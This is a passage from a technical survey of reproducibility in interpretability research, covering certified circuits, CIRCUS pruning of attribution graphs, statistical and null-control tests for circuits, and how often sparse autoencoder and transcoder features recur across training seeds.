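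Suppose someone replaces one image. The random deletion removes that image in a share $p_{del}$ of the runs, so those runs use the same data as before. The replacement can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most $1 - p_{del}$. For $r$ changes the limit is $1 - p_{del}^r$, and a component that started above $\tau$ keeps its majority as long as $\tau - (1 - p_{del}^r)$ is at least one half. With the image settings, $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{del} = 0.6$, one change leaves at least 55% of the votes. Two changes could leave only 31%, so the radius is 1.

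Within the radius, no component can move from certified in to certified out, or the reverse. Anani and colleagues state a stronger theorem, that every certified decision stays exactly the same within the radius, so the certified circuit doesn't change. But their proof shows only that the majority stays on the same side, and a component can keep its majority and still lose its certification. Suppose discovery selects a component from every subset except those that contain one odd image. Before that image is added, the component gets all the votes. Afterwards, 40% of the subsets contain the image, and the component's share falls to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below the required 95%, so the procedure abstains and the component drops out of the circuit.

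The experiments used image classifiers and GPT-2 small. In this table, each circuit has the size that gave it the best accuracy, and the brackets show the share of components or edges it keeps:

| Test data | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
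| OOD-CV, unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| IOI | 100% | 100% (30%) | 100% (13%) |
| Later year | 100% | 100% (4%) | 100% (1%) |
| Harder IOI with distracting text | 79% | 85% (30%) | 91% (30%) |

Each image circuit is for one class, such as crocodiles, and is tested only on images of that class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to every image would score 100%. This may partly explain why the circuits do so much better than the full model, even though they are meant to reproduce its behaviour. The ImageNet row also uses the same photographs for discovery and testing. The large gains depend on the network and the scoring method. In a vision transformer, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two percentage points in peak accuracy. With two other ways of scoring components in the main network, ImageNet accuracy rose by only one or two points.

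Some of the benefit comes from averaging over many subsets, because a simple majority vote on the same 1,000 subsets also beat the ordinary circuit on the image data. The certified circuits did better still, and pictures of what the components respond to suggest why. For the class "digital watch", the certified components responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the components on which the procedure abstained responded to hands and wrists.

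On text, the main benefit of certification is a smaller circuit. The certified IOI circuit has about 4,200 edges and the ordinary one has about 9,700, and both get every answer right. Even the certified circuit is large enough that it may contain several interchangeable routes, so a strict vote is less likely to break it. It is also far too large for a person to read as an explanation.

The text experiments also have much larger radii, from 8 to 59 changes in a set of 100 prompts. A radius of 42 would cover most bootstrap resamples of such a set, which leave out about 37 prompts on average. But each run uses very little data. A deletion rate of 99% leaves one prompt per subset on average, and about 37% of the subsets would be empty, so the result also depends on how the software handles an empty subset. With so few prompts per run, the edges that pass the vote tend to be those that matter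 on almost every prompt. If half the prompts use one mechanism and half use another, the edges specific to either will usually fall short of the threshold. The 50 photographs per class allowed much less deletion, although a radius of 59 also worked on images when there were 1,000 per class.

Anani and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with 40 seeds for the random deletions. The mean Jaccard index was 0.973, above the tentative minimum of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues propose. All 40 repetitions used the same 50 photographs, so they show that 1,000 subsets are enough to make the vote repeatable on those photographs, but not what would happen with 50 new ones.

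### CIRCUS and attribution graphs

Even with the same prompt and scores, the circuit depends on where the analyst sets the cutoff. CIRCUS addresses this problem for attribution graphs, which map how a model gets from one prompt to its next word. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) introduced these graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which imitates the model's MLP blocks using features that are easier to interpret, much like those of a sparse autoencoder. They then trace the computation with the transcoder in place of those blocks.

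The Python library *circuit-tracer* makes attribution graphs whose nodes represent the input tokens, the transcoder features active on the prompt, the possible next tokens, and whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce (error nodes). Each edge represents the direct effect of one node on another. The full graph is usually too large to read, so the analyst prunes its weaker parts.

*CIRCUS* (2026) prunes the same graph with several threshold configurations and keeps only the edges that survive all of them. The resulting circuit is 28 times smaller than the union of the pruned graphs and retains 86% of the full graph's causal influence. Activation patching in the actual model supported this result. The advantage held for 94% of the prompts on a Gemma model and 95% on a Llama model, and the researchers replicated the finding on 50 reasoning tasks.

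The factor of 28 depends partly on the most lenient configuration, since a looser threshold makes the union larger without changing the consensus. If the configurations differ only in the cutoff for a single score, each stricter graph lies inside the more lenient ones, so the consensus is the strictest graph. Comparing configurations adds information only if they rank or remove edges in different ways.

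Strict intersection could still remove a route that the behaviour needs, but a low share of influence retained by the consensus is a warning sign. The paper proves that the lower this share is, the less faithful the circuit is. In a practical test, the researchers used the share to flag uncertain model outputs for a person to check. The flags caught 90% of the outputs that needed checking, and 78% of the flags were correct.

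Because the underlying graph never changes, CIRCUS can't detect a poor transcoder or an unrepresentative prompt. All the pruned versions inherit the same problem.

### Could the result have arisen by chance?

Voting shows whether an edge keeps appearing. A statistical test can check whether the finished circuit is better than one would expect by chance. An early set of tests comes from Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Three of them check strict requirements:

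- **Equivalence:** On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- **Independence:** After the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** Removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researcher has added to it.

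Two circuits that programmers built into small transformers passed all three tests. Researchers discovered the other four circuits in trained models. The circuit for copying repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, the one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test, and the IOI and later-year circuits failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and half of the later-year circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness.

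Two more flexible tests measure whether a circuit is unusually faithful compared with random circuits, and whether removing it does unusual damage. The IOI and later-year circuits failed the strict tests, but they were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they were clearly not random. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a similar check on their 75 copying circuits, and each beat all 100 random edge sets of the same size. Their test was easier to pass because random edges may not connect into complete paths, whereas Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from complete paths.

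Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test found no significant violation. With few prompts, a bad circuit can pass because there is too little data to reject it. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

Random circuits come from the same trained network as the discovered one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes also running the whole analysis on a different network, one that can't contain the mechanism. The title refers to an equivalent test in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard software found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had not corrected for testing thousands of locations at once.

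The researcher makes $B$ control networks, runs the same method on each, and measures how well each explanation fits. If $k$ of them fit at least as well as the explanation of the real network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1}.$$

With 20 controls and $k = 0$, this is 1/21, or about 0.048. A control can be a model with random weights throughout or in just one block, or a copy of the model from partway through training. The researcher can also rotate the activations at random or shuffle the labels. Each kind of control tests a different alternative explanation, so the researcher should report which one they used.

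Méloux and colleagues demonstrated the test on probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information a probe uses may already be present in the words of the review.

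Circuits need a more careful choice of control. A GPT-2 with random weights assigns almost equal probabilities to "Mary" and "John", so there is no behaviour for a circuit to reproduce. If the test measures how closely a circuit matches the network's output probabilities, even a poor circuit could fit the random network well, so the real circuit could fail the test. Randomising one block, or using a partly trained model, may give a fairer comparison.

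### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Work required | Kind of variation or error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap filter | 10 sets of scores | Edges whose sign depends on the sample of prompts |
| Certified Circuits | 1,000 subsets; 2.4 times the cost of one discovery if the software stores the scores | A limited number of changes to the dataset |
| CIRCUS | One graph, pruned several times; flagging outputs adds 16% | The choice of pruning thresholds |
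| Tests against random circuits | 100 random circuits for each flexible test | Circuits no better than random parts of the model |
| Null controls | At least 20 controls for a p-value below 0.05 | Explanations that the method also finds without the mechanism |

The speed of Certified Circuits depends on the discovery method. Running discovery separately on 1,000 subsets of one image class took 1,007 seconds. But the scores are averages over images, so the software can compute each image's scores once and then average them over any subset, which reduced the total to 2.4 seconds. A bootstrap of EAP-IG scores can use the same shortcut. ACDC can't, because each of its decisions depends on which edges it has already removed, so 1,000 subsets would require about 1,000 full runs.

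Some null controls for a probe need at most one forward pass, but for a circuit the researcher has to repeat the discovery on every control network.

### Errors that every run shares

Edge 6 in the voting example got all five votes because the scoring method always overrates it. Real methods also make systematic errors. EAP missed an edge needed for subject–verb agreement, and a vote among repeated runs on the same prompts would produce a stable circuit without that edge.

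The measure used to choose between circuits can also be consistently wrong. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equally large circuits found by EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a fourth method for four language tasks. They scored each circuit's faithfulness by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's, then checked how often its answers matched the model's on new prompts. In 13.2% to 24.4% of the pairs, depending on the discovery method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score matched fewer of the model's answers.

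Some of these reversals are to be expected, because probabilities and answers are different measures, each estimated from only 100 prompts, and a tiny change in probability can change an answer. But Geng and colleagues also made a separate set of circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones, and there they counted 333 reversals that lowered agreement by at least five percentage points.

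Geng and colleagues suspect that the artificial conditions of the test cause these errors. When an analyst replaces everything outside a circuit, the remaining components receive inputs they would never get in normal use, and some circuits may work better than others on these inputs. The error rate depends heavily on the replacement value. For the later-year task, the worse of two edited circuits scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% of pairs when the values came from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the full model's signals in 100 cases where the error had persisted, the better circuit scored higher in 96. They chose both the cases and the signals, so this shows that the artificial inputs can cause the error, but not how often they do.

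A larger vote with the same score wouldn't correct any of this, so the analyst has to change the score or the test. One option is CEAP, which Wu and colleagues designed to correct a ranking error in EAP-IG and which could be used in any of the voting procedures. Another is to compare the candidate circuits under several replacement values. If the circuits' order reverses from one value to another, the analyst shouldn't choose between them on the faithfulness score alone.

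## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features when they are retrained?

Voting across discovery runs only works if every run selects from the same list of parts. This is true of attention heads, because head 9 in layer 9 is the same head in every analysis of a model. But a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to learn its features, so retraining it may produce a different set. Two analyses that use separately trained SAEs can then disagree before the search for a circuit begins.

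### What the training rewards

An SAE turns an activation $h$ into feature strengths $z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$ and rebuilds it as $\hat{h} = W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{reg}(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many features at once, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the classic design, $f$ is a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and the penalty is the sum of the feature strengths. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need a penalty.

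An SAE's loss depends on how well it reconstructs the activations and on the sparsity penalty, not on what its features mean, so two SAEs with different features can have the same loss. The SAE-training seed sets the random initial weights, and training can settle in any of many local optima, which are solutions that no small change would improve. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give this as the mathematical reason why SAEs trained with different seeds can learn different features.

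### Matching the features of two runs

The order of the features in an SAE is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers therefore compare directions, using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The usual threshold for a match is 0.7, which allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce a match this close, because random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly all close to right angles to each other. In the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, even the best match for a given direction among 16,384 random ones would typically score only about 0.14.

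The threshold is still a judgement. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues chose it after exploring SAEs of different sizes on GPT-2, but they used 0.4 for two SAEs on a Gemma model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues took the GPT-2 threshold for *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). A stricter threshold makes every SAE look less stable, although they found that it didn't change which types of SAE were the most stable.

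Researchers also have to decide whether two features may share a match. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each feature in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize the average similarity. Gerasimov and colleagues matched each feature to its nearest neighbour. Both teams also tried the other rule, and it made almost no difference.

### Why one study finds 30% and another 75%

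Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, but with different seeds. For an SAE with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features had a match in the second run, compared with 42% for one with about 33,000 features on Pythia-160M. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

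Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, again changing only the seed. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a match. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 10% of the features were unstable, reappearing in at most 5% of the runs, and 52% were stable, reappearing in at least 95%. (Another table in the paper gives 8% and 45% for the same model, layer and dictionary size.) For the overall average to be 75%, the remaining 38% must reappear in about 60% of the runs on average.

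The average reappearance rate is the figure to compare with the results for pairs of SAEs, because it is also the share of features one should expect to find in a second run:

| | Llama 3 8B | Pythia-160M | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Paulo and Belrose | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| Features in each SAE | 131,000 | 33,000 | 16,000 |
| Source of the activations | An MLP block | An MLP block | The residual stream |
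| Vectors that must match | Encoder and decoder | Encoder and decoder | Decoder only |
| Features found in a second run | 30% | 42% | 75% |

Every difference in this table could contribute to the gap. The matching rule certainly could explain part of it, because requiring both the decoder and encoder vectors to match can only lower the number of matched features. A decoder vector is the direction a feature adds to the reconstruction, while an encoder vector determines when the feature fires.

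The model and the number of features don't seem to fully explain the differences in results. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 33,000 features on a version of Pythia-160M. At layer 7, 57% of the features were stable, more than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose could match between two runs. Adding features doesn't have a consistent effect. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap as they added features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that going from 33,000 to 66,000 features at layer 7 raised the unstable share from 10% to 47% on Pythia but lowered it from 7% to 5% on GPT-2.

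Both results are therefore plausible for their own settings, but neither holds for SAEs in general. The GPT-2 results also vary with depth. With 16,000 features, the unstable share was 22% at layer 4 and 3% at layer 10.

### What the unstable features respond to

Unstable features fire less often, on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also tend to respond more to a word's spelling than to its role in a sentence. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from the text that activates it. A typical unstable feature was described as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while a stable one was described as responding to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Among features whose descriptions scored reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. GPT-5 could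 tell whether a feature was stable from its description alone with 88% accuracy on 100 examples.

Some of the features that don't recur are still easy to interpret. One feature in the Pythia study fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, on a scale from 0 to 1, for predicting where it would fire. The most similar feature in the second run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to single characters inside longer words. A researcher with only the second SAE would have had no reason to suspect that such a feature could be found.

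To see how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of them and measured the effect on the reconstruction. They also fed the altered reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted the next token. They compared the results with those from switching off stable features, using four times as many unstable features because these fire less often. Switching off the unstable features still did much less damage on both measures.

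These averages over ordinary text are reassuring for someone who wants a general picture of what the network represents, but less so for an auditor looking for rare behaviour. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 could be essential on that token and barely affect the average.

### Types of SAE and length of training

The design of the SAE has a large effect on stability. Gerasimov and colleagues compared five types on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,000 features. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

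| Type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
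| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work under several limits at once, and JumpReLU learns a separate firing threshold for each feature.

The classic ReLU design has almost no unstable features, but it reproduces the activations less accurately. Within the TopK type, allowing more active features improves accuracy and lowers stability. However, stability doesn't always require lower accuracy. The SAEs in the last JumpReLU row and the largest TopK row both explain 90.2% of the variance, but 3.8% of the JumpReLU features are unstable, against 11.8% for TopK, although the JumpReLU SAE uses more features per token. Researchers can also improve stability in other ways, such as pooling features from several runs.

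Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU SAEs, and they mention earlier studies of GPT-2 in which more than 90% of ReLU features recurred. But ReLU SAEs are not always stable. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with the same kind of penalty but trained one version to preserve the network's final output instead of the activations at one layer. That version's features were not robust across seeds. Many different sets of activations can lead to nearly the same output, so this training goal probably leaves the SAE more freedom in which features it learns.

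Longer training reduces instability up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their main TopK design on 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features fell early on and then levelled off at about 8%, while the stable share kept growing, but ever more slowly. Some features therefore fail to recur for reasons other than a lack of data.

### Plausible features from random networks

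Researchers usually judge an SAE by whether its features have clear descriptions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this standard on networks that had learned little or nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of a similar size. In one version they kept the trained token embeddings, and in another they used the model's weights from before training. They trained TopK SAEs on all of these networks and on the original trained models.

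A language model then described 100 features from each SAE. To score a description, the researchers marked tokens in new text and had the language model judge from the description whether these were the tokens that activated the feature. Many SAEs from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones, though the gap was wider for the smallest models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where a token got a new random vector each time it appeared.

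A random network can produce describable features because it still passes on information about its input. If the token "cat" always enters as the same vector, the activations it produces will have something in common even after several random layers, and an SAE can learn a feature for "cat". Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few. In trained networks, the features became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. SAEs therefore capture something extra in a trained network, as Heap and colleagues accept, but the average description score does not reflect this difference.

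Reproducibility distinguishes trained networks from random ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, leaving most features unstable across a wide range of matching thresholds, though their descriptions could still score highly. Retraining is therefore a useful check on a feature that looks convincing. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because the training text or the SAE's design can make a feature recur whether or not the network uses it.

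### The same space with different axes

When a feature fails to recur, the new SAE may have missed what it represents, or it may represent the same information with different features. Suppose the directions of three concepts are the axes $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. One SAE learns exactly these. A second SAE learns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2).$$

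These vectors also have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so they span the same three-dimensional space. But the cosine similarities of each one with the three axes are 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 in some order. The highest value is 0.67, just below the threshold, so a study would report that the two SAEs share no features.

The two sets aren't equally good for every activation. The activation $(3,3,0)$ needs two features from the first SAE, with strengths of 3 and 3, but all three from the second, with strengths of 4, 1 and 1. The activation $(1,0,0)$ would need a negative strength in the second SAE, which SAEs don't allow. If most activations look like these, training will favour the first set. Training could produce either set only if the activations fit both about equally well, or if this part of the space contributes so little to the reconstruction that the choice of set barely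 affects the training loss.

Gerasimov and colleagues think much of the instability in real SAEs comes from this kind of ambiguity. They measured the effective rank of the features' directions, which is roughly the number of dimensions the directions spread over. Unstable features spread over 59–65% of the available dimensions, while equally large sets of stable features spread over about 80%. The main dimensions of the unstable features in one run also captured the unstable features of other runs well. A simple classifier trained to recognise one run's unstable features by their direction worked nearly as well on another run.

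So the unstable features come from a recognisable part of the space, but that part spans 59–65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500. This is much larger than a small subspace in which one SAE merely rotates the axes of another, and it has plenty of room for features that represent different things.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed that the mechanism can work, at least in artificial data. They created 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, 80 with unrestricted directions and 20 confined to a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The part of the space that the SAEs used for these features was still more similar across seeds than chance would predict.

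Even here, rotation within the plane can't fully explain the match rate of 25%. About a quarter of all directions in a plane meet the 0.7 threshold for matching a given feature. If a second SAE had 20 features pointing in random directions in the same plane, at least one of them would almost certainly match. The lower rate suggests that the learned features point partly out of the plane or bunch together in a few directions. Gerasimov and colleagues say that the test doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) argues more generally that results on artificial data come from particular data distributions and training settings, so it remains unclear when SAEs recover the true features and when they fail.

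### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts may have no single correct direction for an SAE to find. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B represents concepts with many related values, such as days, years, colours and temperatures. The activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle, with neighbouring days next to each other. The shape also affects the model's output, which changed gradually as the researchers moved an activation from Wednesday to Thursday.

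An SAE could represent a circle with a small group of features that are all active together. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs instead used many more features than the shape requires, and each tended to cover only part of it. For calendar years, most of the SAEs had some features that fired on years ending in a particular digit and others that indicated the decade.

An SAE can represent a circle with many different sets of features. Suppose one SAE has features at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Any point on the circle lies at or between two of them, so two active features are enough to reconstruct it. Features at 60, 180 and 300 degrees work equally well. But each of these is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in the first set, a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none of them match.

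Bhalla and colleagues argue from the geometry that different runs can produce different but equally valid features, but they didn't measure this across seeds. This ambiguity can't explain every failure to match. If both SAEs have a feature every 20 degrees around the circle, each feature is at most 10 degrees from one in the other SAE and matches it easily. The ambiguity matters most when an SAE has only a few features for a concept, or when the concept varies in many dimensions at once.

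If Bhalla and colleagues are right, researchers should compare groups of features instead of single ones. A group that covers the days of the week may recur in every run even though no single feature in it does.

### Changing the number of features

The SAEs compared so far were the same size. The analyst also has to choose that size, and Leask and colleagues show that the choice changes what a feature is. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones.

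Some of the transferred features improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so they must have represented something it lacked. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the closest features in the SAE with 768 had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Other transferred features made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same information, which was then counted twice. These features had to replace similar ones in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them.

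Larger SAEs also combine concepts that smaller ones represent separately. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six features and represent a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine features can instead learn one for each combination and represent the same input with only "blue square". Training rewards this because one active feature is sparser than two, even though the nine features contain no new information.

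To see whether real features are combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of another. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. These parts resembled the features of smaller SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown was far from complete.

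The 0.7 threshold can also wrongly match a combined feature with its parts. If "blue" and "square" are at right angles and contribute equally, the direction for "blue square" has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, with each of them. It would count as a match for both, although it fires on far fewer inputs than either. A combination of three such parts has a similarity of 0.577 with each part and would match none of them.

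Leask and colleagues recommend trying several autoencoder sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is sensible for a practical tool such as a classifier, but in an audit it adds another setting that two competent analysts could choose differently.

### Attribution graphs from retrained transcoders

Attribution graphs use features as parts of an explanation, and these features usually come from transcoders. *CIRCUS* keeps the transcoder fixed, so it can't show whether retraining would change the graph. No published study seems to have compared complete graphs built with retrained transcoders, but two studies from late 2026 each cover part of the question.

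Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, retrained the transcoders but compared their features, not whole graphs. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, with different seeds, and required both the encoder and the decoder vectors to match:

| Features in each transcoder | Features with a match | Share of all features | Share of activations |
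|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 30% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 25% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 22% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 14% |

The last column accounts for some features firing more often than others. Even in the smallest transcoders, about 70% of the activity comes from features that the second run didn't find.

Most of the features that do recur are near copies of a single neuron in the MLP block. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these neuron features, meaning that their input and output directions are nearly the same as the neuron's. In the transcoders with 32,000 features, about 94% of the neuron features recurred, compared with about 9% of the others. Part of the reason may be that training barely changed many of the others. In a pair of TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, they still pointed partly in their random starting directions,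 with a median similarity of 0.48. Those directions differ between seeds, so such features would differ too. In a JumpReLU transcoder, however, most of the active features moved much further from where they started.

For all but one of the transcoders tested, neuron features made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers. Assuming a 40% share, about 43% of these nodes would have a counterpart after retraining if neuron features and other features each recur in graphs as often as they did in the retraining experiment. The percentage would be lower in early layers, where neuron features are rarer. This is only a rough estimate, because the rates come from different transcoders, and a feature that exists in both runs may still be missing from one of the graphs.

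Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, compared graphs directly, but with SAEs instead of transcoders. The study covers TopK SAEs on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M, trained with six different seeds. Each graph records how strongly every feature in the first layer affects every feature in the second. Li tried to reconstruct the graph of one seed from that of another and scored the result as

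$$s = 1 - \frac{\|A - \hat{A}\|^2}{\|A\|^2},$$

where $A$ is the original graph and $\hat{A}$ the reconstruction. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an empty graph scores 0.

When Li matched features one to one, the score was only 0.22. It rose to 0.57 when each feature could match a combination of features in the other SAE, which supports the idea that different seeds often divide the same information differently. Only 20% of the first-layer features matched a single feature in the other run.

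A graph shows only the features that are active on the prompt. For these features, combinations reached a score of 0.85 when Li could use every feature in the other SAE, but 0.47 when Li could use only its active features. Most of the missing information was in features just below the activation cutoff. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%.

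As in circuit discovery, the cutoff can therefore produce graphs with different nodes even when two seeds have much the same connections. The scores also compare the strengths of connections, so they don't measure whether a person reading both graphs would describe the computation the same way.

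## Can learned features be made reproducible without losing accuracy?

Retraining an SAE with a new seed can replace a large share of its features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should respond by making agreement between training runs a main standard for judging SAEs, rather than concluding, as some researchers do, that SAE features are only a convenient way to describe activations. Without this agreement, researchers have to interpret the features again after every run and can't easily check circuits built from someone else's features.

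Most proposed remedies restrict which features an SAE can learn. This can make the SAE reconstruct activations less accurately, and it can also make training runs agree for reasons unrelated to the network.

### The proposed measure

Song and colleagues compare two SAEs with a score called PW-MCC (pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient):

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\left|\cos\left(a_i, a'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|.$$

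Each SAE has $F$ features, with directions $a_i$ in one SAE and $a'_j$ in the other, and $\pi$ pairs each feature of one with exactly one feature of the other. A score of 1 means the features are the same apart from their order, scale and sign. Because the score is an average, a value of 0.80 could mean 80% of the features are identical and the rest are at right angles to their partners, or that every feature is 37 degrees from its partner.

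TopK SAEs with 16,384 features reached 0.80 on one layer of Pythia-160M. About 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. A language model rated how alike the descriptions in these pairs were, averaging 8.3 out of 10, compared with 1.7 for the least similar pairs. Average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequent features and 0.51 for the rarest.

Song and colleagues got the 0.80 by searching over training settings and keeping those with the highest agreement across three runs. They also found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs, while Gerasimov and colleagues found the opposite on GPT-2. Many features of the ReLU SAEs in the Pythia experiment almost never fired, which lowers an average over all features and may explain part of the difference.

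### When two runs should find the same features

Suppose every activation really is a sum of at most $k$ features from a fixed set. Song and colleagues use a known theorem to show that two SAEs must then learn the same features, apart from order and scale, if three conditions hold:

- Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly with at most $k$ features.
- No two different combinations of $k$ features add up to the same activation (the spark condition).
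- The data contain enough different combinations of features.

Whether the spark condition holds depends on $k$, the number of features that can be active at once. Suppose three features point along $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. If only one can be active, every activation has a single explanation. If two can be active, the activation $(1,1)$ could come from the third feature alone or from the first two together.

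The theorem guarantees recovery from a suitable set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ examples. For 16 features with three active, that is 940,800 examples. A much smaller set can be enough: in an artificial test of this size, Song and colleagues used only 50,000 examples, and TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the formula gives more than $10^{360}$. Real SAEs also leave some reconstruction error. The theorem explains why sparsity helps, but it can't guarantee agreement for a language model.

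An SAE of the wrong size also lowers agreement between runs. When Song and colleagues trained an SAE with 160 features on data with 80 true ones, its similarity to the true features was 0.95, but the similarity between separate runs was only 0.77. With spare capacity, several learned features can be good matches for one true feature, and different runs learn different ones. With 80 features for 800 true ones, the scores fell to 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows how many true features a language model has, or whether it has a definite number.

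### Tying features to the data

An ordinary SAE can place a feature anywhere in activation space. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, allow only weighted averages of real activations, or points close to them. They group the activations into 32,000 clusters and keep the cluster centres $C$ fixed. The features are then

$$D = WC + \Lambda,$$

where each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1, and $\Lambda$ is a small correction. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$.

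On the vision model DINOv2, with 2,000 features, the average similarity of matched features rose from 0.54 for a TopK SAE to 0.93. The share of variance explained fell only slightly, from 89.5% to 89.3%.

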